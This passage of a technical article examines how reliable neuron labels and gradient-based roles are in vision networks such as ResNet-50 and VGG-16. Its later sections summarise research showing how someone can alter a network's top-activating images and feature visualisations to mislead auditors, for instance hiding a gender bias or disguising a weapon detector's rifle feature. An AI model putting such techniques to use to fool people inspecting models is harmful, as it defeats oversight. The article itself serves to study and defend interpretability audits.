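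Because the impacts are absolute values, small effects on thousands of unrelated images can add up to a large total even if they cancel out on average. The figures therefore don't prove that weaker activations represent a second concept, although in some neurons they do. For example, neuron 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones, so labelling methods that use only the top images miss the dogs.

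Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts fitted to its whole range of activations. The formula for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Such a formula predicts an activation for any image, which makes a stricter kind of ablation possible. Instead of replacing the activation with a constant, the researchers replaced it with the value that the explanation predicts:

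score = 1 − (change in loss with the predicted activation ÷ change in loss with the mean activation)

Both changes are sums of absolute values over the test images. The score is 1 if the explanation predicts the activation so well that the loss doesn't change, and 0 if it does no better than the mean. Because the score depends on the network's output, an error in the explanation counts for more where the network relies on the neuron.

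In ResNet-50's last block, the average score was 0.017 for Network Dissection's labels, 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect's and 0.073 for the best weighted sums. By this measure, even the best explanations capture only a small part of the activation that the network uses. Some of the shortfall may come from the image-text model used to detect each concept, but the methods ranked similarly with a model from another family.

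A label that describes only a neuron's top images can also lead a researcher to misread an ablation. Suppose neuron 136 is labelled "snow" and has a positive weight to "Siberian husky", and removing it makes the network miss many huskies. The researcher might conclude that the network recognises huskies by their background, but the errors might come from losing the neuron's weaker response to the dogs themselves. Measuring the drop in accuracy separately for huskies in snow and huskies on grass would help show which explanation is right.

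## How depth and architecture make gradient-based roles unreliable

A neuron's class gradient is most reliable when only an average and a weighted sum separate the neuron from the logits. Each additional layer between them can make the gradient depend more on the image, and skip connections, normalisation and pooling affect how much. A neuron's concept label can also be unreliable, because the images that activate the neuron most can change while the classifier's predictions stay almost the same.

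### The exact case at the last layer

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes a common design in which convolutions feed global average pooling, which reduces each activation map to its mean. If a single final layer turns these means into logits, the logit of class c is

z_c = bias + sum of w_kc × (mean activation of channel k) over all channels k

where w_kc is the weight from channel k to class c. With N positions in a map, the gradient at every position is w_kc ÷ N, whatever the image shows.

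Because the logit gradient is constant, one image is enough to find its class average, and activation times gradient exactly equals the drop in the logit when the channel is set to zero. The probability gradient still varies because of the softmax.

The exact case doesn't apply to every "last convolutional layer". It doesn't apply in VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers after its last convolution. In ResNet-50, it applies to the output of the last block, but not to the last convolution inside that block, which is followed by a normalisation, an addition and a ReLU. Studying only the neurons where the exact case applies avoids the problems of depth, but it leaves most of the network unexplained and doesn't make the labels more accurate.

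### Gates and linear regions

A ReLU works like a gate that is open only when its input is positive. A route from an earlier neuron to a logit contributes to the gradient only if every gate along it is open. The weights are fixed after training, but which gates are open depends on the image.

Suppose a wheel neuron with activation a and a snow neuron with activation s feed two later neurons, u = ReLU(a − s) and v = ReLU(a + s − 4), and the car logit is 2u − 3v.

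| a | s | u | v | Gradient for the wheel neuron | Activation × gradient | Logit lost when a goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wheel neuron has four different gradients for the same class, including two at the same activation of 3 in the first two rows. Each combination of open and closed gates defines a linear region, a set of inputs on which the network is exactly linear. The gradient is constant within a region but can jump at its boundary. In the second row, the slope of −1 holds only until a falls to 2, where both gates close, so the product of activation and gradient overstates the neuron's effect by a factor of three.

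A neuron in VGG-16's first layer has 14 layers of ReLU gates above it, so even a small change in its activation may cross several boundaries between linear regions, where the gradient can change. Ablation measures the effect of a large change directly, but needs an extra run of the network for each neuron and image. Path integration adds up the gradients across regions, but needs one backward pass per step. No single gradient holds for all images, so neither method can provide one.

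### Shattered gradients

The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this affects gradients in untrained networks with random weights. Their first networks had one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. The gradients of a 50-layer network with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, fell in between.

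They also derived how fast the similarity disappears for a neuron L layers below the output. The calculation assumes two inputs that each activate half the neurons in every layer, with a quarter of the neurons active on both. A given route through L layers is then open for one input with a probability of (1/2)^L and for both with a probability of (1/4)^L. Because the weights are random, different routes are uncorrelated, and only routes open for both inputs make their gradients similar:

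correlation between the two gradients = (1/4)^L ÷ (1/2)^L = 1/2^L

A skip connection gives the gradient a path without a gate. In a plain layer, the gradient's variance stays the same and its covariance between the two inputs halves. If both start at 1, the plain layer gives 1 and 0.5. The skip connection adds 1 to each, giving 2 and 1.5, so the correlation is multiplied by 3/4 per layer instead of 1/2.

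Batch normalisation slows the decay much further, to a correlation of roughly 1/(β√L), where β scales what each layer adds to the skip connection. The last column of the table uses this formula with β = 1.

| Layers above the neuron | Plain network | Skip connections | Skip connections and batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.003 | 0.22 |

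For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues give correlations of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1. (The short formula would give 1 in the second case, because it is accurate only when β²L is large.)

A low correlation undermines class averages. If the gradients on n images have equal variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the typical size of their average, relative to a single gradient, is

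√(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With 100 images and ρ = 0.001, this is 0.105, compared with 0.1 for unrelated gradients. Such an average is almost entirely due to chance, and another 100 images could reverse its sign. With ρ = 0.32, it is 0.57, so most of the average reflects something the images share.

Balduzzi and colleagues observed this shrinkage in convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers, using CIFAR-10 photographs. As depth increased, the average gradient over a batch of images shrank quickly in plain networks and much less in networks with skip connections.

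These results don't show how unstable gradients are in a trained classifier. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Photographs of the same class may also share more open gates than the calculation assumes. If 90 per cent of the neurons active on one photograph are also active on the other, the same argument gives a correlation of 0.9^L, or 0.35 after ten layers and 0.005 after 50. *Choose Your Neuron* found a rank correlation of 0.817 within classes in a trained VGG-16, but in a layer only three below the logits. Measuring the correlation within classes at the neuron's own layer would show whether a class average is meaningful there, and would take little extra computation once one has the gradients for each image.

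SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, which smooths out some of the jumps. It needs a backward pass for every copy, and the result describes inputs near the image rather than the image itself.

Balduzzi and colleagues prevent shattering at the start of training by pairing ReLUs that receive opposite inputs and initializing them with opposite weights. Each pair then computes W × ReLU(x) − W × ReLU(−x) = W × x, so the gates have no effect. With this initialization, networks of about 200 layers without skip connections trained about as well as a comparable network with them. However, the method requires training a new network, and the gates take effect as soon as the paired weights are no longer opposite.

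### Skip connections, normalisation and pooling

In a residual network such as ResNet-50, most blocks compute an output x + F(x), where F stands for the block's own convolutions. Leaving aside the ReLU after the addition, the gradient for a channel at the block's input is

gradient of the same channel at the output + gradient through F

If these terms are 0.5 and −0.2, the gradient is their sum, 0.3. The first term carries part of a later channel's gradient directly back to the earlier channel, which makes the gradient more stable.

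Skip connections also make it less clear what counts as the neuron. Suppose the skip connection brings an activation of 3 into a channel and the block's own convolutions add 1, for a total of 4. Setting the convolutions' output to zero leaves 3, while setting the block's output to zero leaves nothing. A researcher has to specify which of these outputs a role describes, and testing both doubles the work.

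Batch normalisation replaces a value x with γ × (x − μ) ÷ σ + δ. In a trained network, γ, μ, σ and δ are constants, so the gradient is multiplied by the same factor, γ ÷ σ, for every image. During training, however, μ and σ come from the current batch, so the gradient for one image depends on the others in the batch. Switching the network to inference mode avoids this.

Batch normalisation also affects which gates are open. In the untrained 50-layer plain networks that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, most neurons were active on about half the inputs with batch normalisation, but were almost always active or almost always inactive without it. Batch normalisation therefore makes fuller use of the neurons, but it can also make their gradients less stable, because gates that switch between inputs can make the gradient vary. In their analysis, it stabilises gradients only when combined with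 skip connections.

ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, uses layer normalisation, which computes its mean and spread from each image. It normalises the channels between the final average pooling and the last layer, so even neurons at that stage don't have constant gradients. If the spread across channels is twice as large for one image as for another, dividing by the spread alone halves the gradient. Raising one channel also changes the mean and spread used for all the others. ConvNeXt also replaces ReLU with GELU, a smooth curve, so the gradient changes gradually instead of jumping between linear regions.

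Treating the normalised values as the neurons would restore the exact case, because each value has a fixed weight to every logit. But each normalised value depends on all the channels, so the labels given to the original neurons may not fit it.

A brief search found no study of class gradients for ConvNeXt neurons. In the resampling test, the Network Dissection labels for ConvNeXt neurons were far less stable than those for ResNet-50 neurons.

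Max pooling passes the gradient only to the position with the highest activation. If a 2 × 2 square has activations of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the pooled value has a gradient of 4, the first position gets a gradient of 4 and the others get 0. Raising the second activation from 3 to 4.9 has no effect, but raising it above 5 moves the gradient to the second position.

The product for the first position is 5 × 4 = 20. If the later layers respond linearly, removing the whole channel lowers the score by 20, as predicted. Removing only the first position lowers it by 8, because the maximum falls from 5 to 3. Max pooling therefore causes more error in claims about where in an image a neuron matters than in claims about the whole channel. Ablating positions one at a time would correct the error, but needs an extra run for each position.

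### Early neurons and shared features

An edge detector in an early layer can feed later detectors for wheels, windows, fences and antlers. Some of these raise the car logit and others lower it, so the edge detector's net effect on that logit depends on the image.

Suppose the edge detector has gradients of 3, −2.5, 2 and −2.3 for the car logit on four photographs of cars, while a wheel detector near the output has a gradient of 0.5 on all of them. The edge detector's average is 0.05, a tenth of the wheel detector's, yet on each photograph the logit is four to six times as sensitive to the edge detector. A class average can therefore be small because large effects of opposite sign cancel. Even a clear average would be weak evidence of a role specific to cars if the edge detector had similar averages for many other classes.

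The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Removing early neurons did more damage than removing later ones in the networks Morcos and colleagues studied, so early neurons do matter. In the small face-recognition network, a first-layer neuron ranked near the top for most people, but the ranking ignored the sign, so the neuron might have counted for some people and against others.

One could test this more directly by using the channel contributions that Melander and colleagues calculated for ResNet-50 to count how often a channel's contribution changes sign within a class.

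*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compares explanation methods at every convolutional layer of a VGG11 and every block of a ResNet-18. But it measures how well heatmaps locate the relevant part of an image, not how stable a neuron's gradient is.

Reporting the share of images with a positive gradient and the gradient's average magnitude, alongside the class average, would reveal mixed signs without further backward passes. These figures may show that an early neuron has no single role for the class. One can instead measure its effect on a later neuron with a known concept, such as a wheel detector. The path to that neuron passes through fewer gates than the path to the class score, but there are many pairs to test, with 32,768 between a layer of 64 neurons and a layer of 512.

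### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this for heatmaps. They randomised the weights of an Inception v3 network in 17 stages, starting at the output, and after each stage compared the new heatmaps with the originals. They repeated the test on small networks that classify digits and clothing.

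Randomizing the network's weights changed the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network.

When each pixel was multiplied by its gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the rank correlation between the new and original values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying a picture by random numbers leaves much of it visible but scrambles the signs of its values.

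Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks had to memorise. Gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the image, although the network had learned no real connection between images and classes.

Ranking neurons by activation times gradient could have the same weakness as the pixel products. Suppose three neurons have activations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and randomising the later layers gives them gradients of −0.8, 1.1 and 0.6. The products are −8, 1.1 and 0.06. Ranking them by absolute value would still give the same order as the activations, although the gradients are meaningless. A fair test has to compare signed values and leave out inactive neurons, whose product is zero both before and after randomisation.

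The label should behave differently from the gradient in such a test. Randomising only the layers after a neuron doesn't affect its activations, so the label should stay the same. Randomising the neuron's own weights, or those of earlier layers, should usually change both the label and the gradient.

A brief search found no study that applies weight randomisation to rankings of neurons. The closest is *SUNY* (2023), which randomises the layers of a VGG16 and shows that two kinds of heatmap, one of them based on filters, change markedly for an example image. It does not compare the order of the filters before and after randomisation.

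The test needs only a few random networks and backward passes, but its results need careful interpretation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that coarse heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's look more alike after randomisation because of their low resolution. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomising the top layers leaves some statistics of the activations nearly unchanged, so even a sound explanation can stay partly similar. A method can also do well because its explanations contain random noise. Failing badly is therefore a good reason to distrust a method, but passing shows only that its output depends on the weights.

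### Changing the top images

Researchers often label a neuron by the images that activate it most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that someone with access to a network can replace these images for every neuron in a layer. They did this in an AlexNet with about 56.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

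The table shows how much the meaning of the top images changed, measured with CLIP, where 0 means no change. It also gives the rank correlation between each neuron's activations before and after, averaged over the layer.

| Layer | Change in meaning of the top images | Rank correlation of activations | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.68 | 56.1% |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.61 | 56.3% |
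| 3 | 0.127 | 0.57 | 56.1% |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.55 | 56.2% |
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.53 | 56.2% |

The early layers were hardest to change. Nanfack and colleagues suggest this is because fewer adjustable weights come before them and the rest of the network depends on the basic information they extract. Neurons in later layers, which tend to have the most meaningful labels, were easier to change. The results for an EfficientNet were similar.

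In another test on the fifth layer, goldfish photographs appeared among the top ten images of many neurons, and accuracy was 56.3 per cent. The altered neurons respond strongly to goldfish, so the top images are correct but misleading about the neurons' other responses. This is possible because a neuron's few top images account for very little of its effect on the output, as the ablation experiments on ResNet-50 showed.

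Such changes could hide a bias. Nanfack and colleagues altered 200 neurons with human-related descriptions so that their top images included a more even mix of men and women. The network remained about as biased as before. The gap between the shares of male and female baseball players it recognised fell only from 77 to 73 percentage points.

### Changing synthetic images

Feature visualisation creates a synthetic image by starting with noise and adjusting the pixels to increase a neuron's activation. In the AlexNet experiments, these images mostly stayed the same when the neurons' top photographs changed. One neuron's synthetic image still suggested a cat detector, although most of that neuron's top photographs showed goldfish. Comparing the two kinds of image would have revealed the mismatch. But *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) reports that both can change together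 in AlexNet with practically no loss of accuracy, so agreement between them does not guarantee that either is reliable.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) replaced the visualisations of all the neurons in Inception-V1's last layer, and accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a ResNet-50, they made the visualisations of all 512 neurons in one layer nearly identical without changing accuracy. Both manipulations involved adding parts to the network that someone inspecting its architecture could find.

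In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results without changing the architecture. They made the visualisation of a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output neuron show features of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent, and the neuron still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly.

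In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, such a change lowered accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest networks, but by only 2 to 5 points in the widest.

Another experiment by Bareeva and colleagues shows how a false label can make an otherwise accurate account of a feature's role misleading. They trained a vision-transformer weapon detector to classify assault rifles as harmless. Afterwards, the visualisation of its rifle feature showed a penguin. A correct measure of contribution would still show that the feature counts towards "non-weapon", but an auditor who trusted the visualisation would conclude that the model treats penguins as evidence against weapons.

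Their remedy is to check the photographs that activate the feature most. Most of these stayed the same, about 91 of the top 100 for the rifle feature and 72 for the wolf spider neuron. The check needs labelled test images and may work less well on unusual ones. It also fails if someone has changed the top photographs as well. A safer label would have to fit weaker activations too, which takes more images and usually makes the description more complex.

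### Unreliable labels without manipulation

Visualisations can mislead even if nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues made visualisations for the last-layer neurons of an ordinary Inception-V1, ran them through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and higher only in the last third.

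A synthetic image of a cat therefore activates the "cat" neuron largely through a different path in the network than a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always combining visualisations with photographs. This means each hypothesis needs a separate test.

Small changes to the probing images can also change labels. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to images with pixel values from 0 to 1. This changed the labels of up to 28 per cent of neurons in the deeper layers of a VGG16. Some of the new labels may be close in meaning to the old ones. On a language-based score where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the original and new descriptions was 0.89 in an early layer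 and 0.83 in the last convolutional layer. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the averages were 0.84 and 0.74.

Deliberately modifying fewer than 10 per cent of the probing images had a much larger effect, changing the labels of more than 80 per cent of neurons. Auditors can make such tampering harder by collecting the images independently, but they have to pay for the collection. Repeating the labelling with several noisy copies of the images would identify the fragile labels, but would require computing a full set of activations for each copy.
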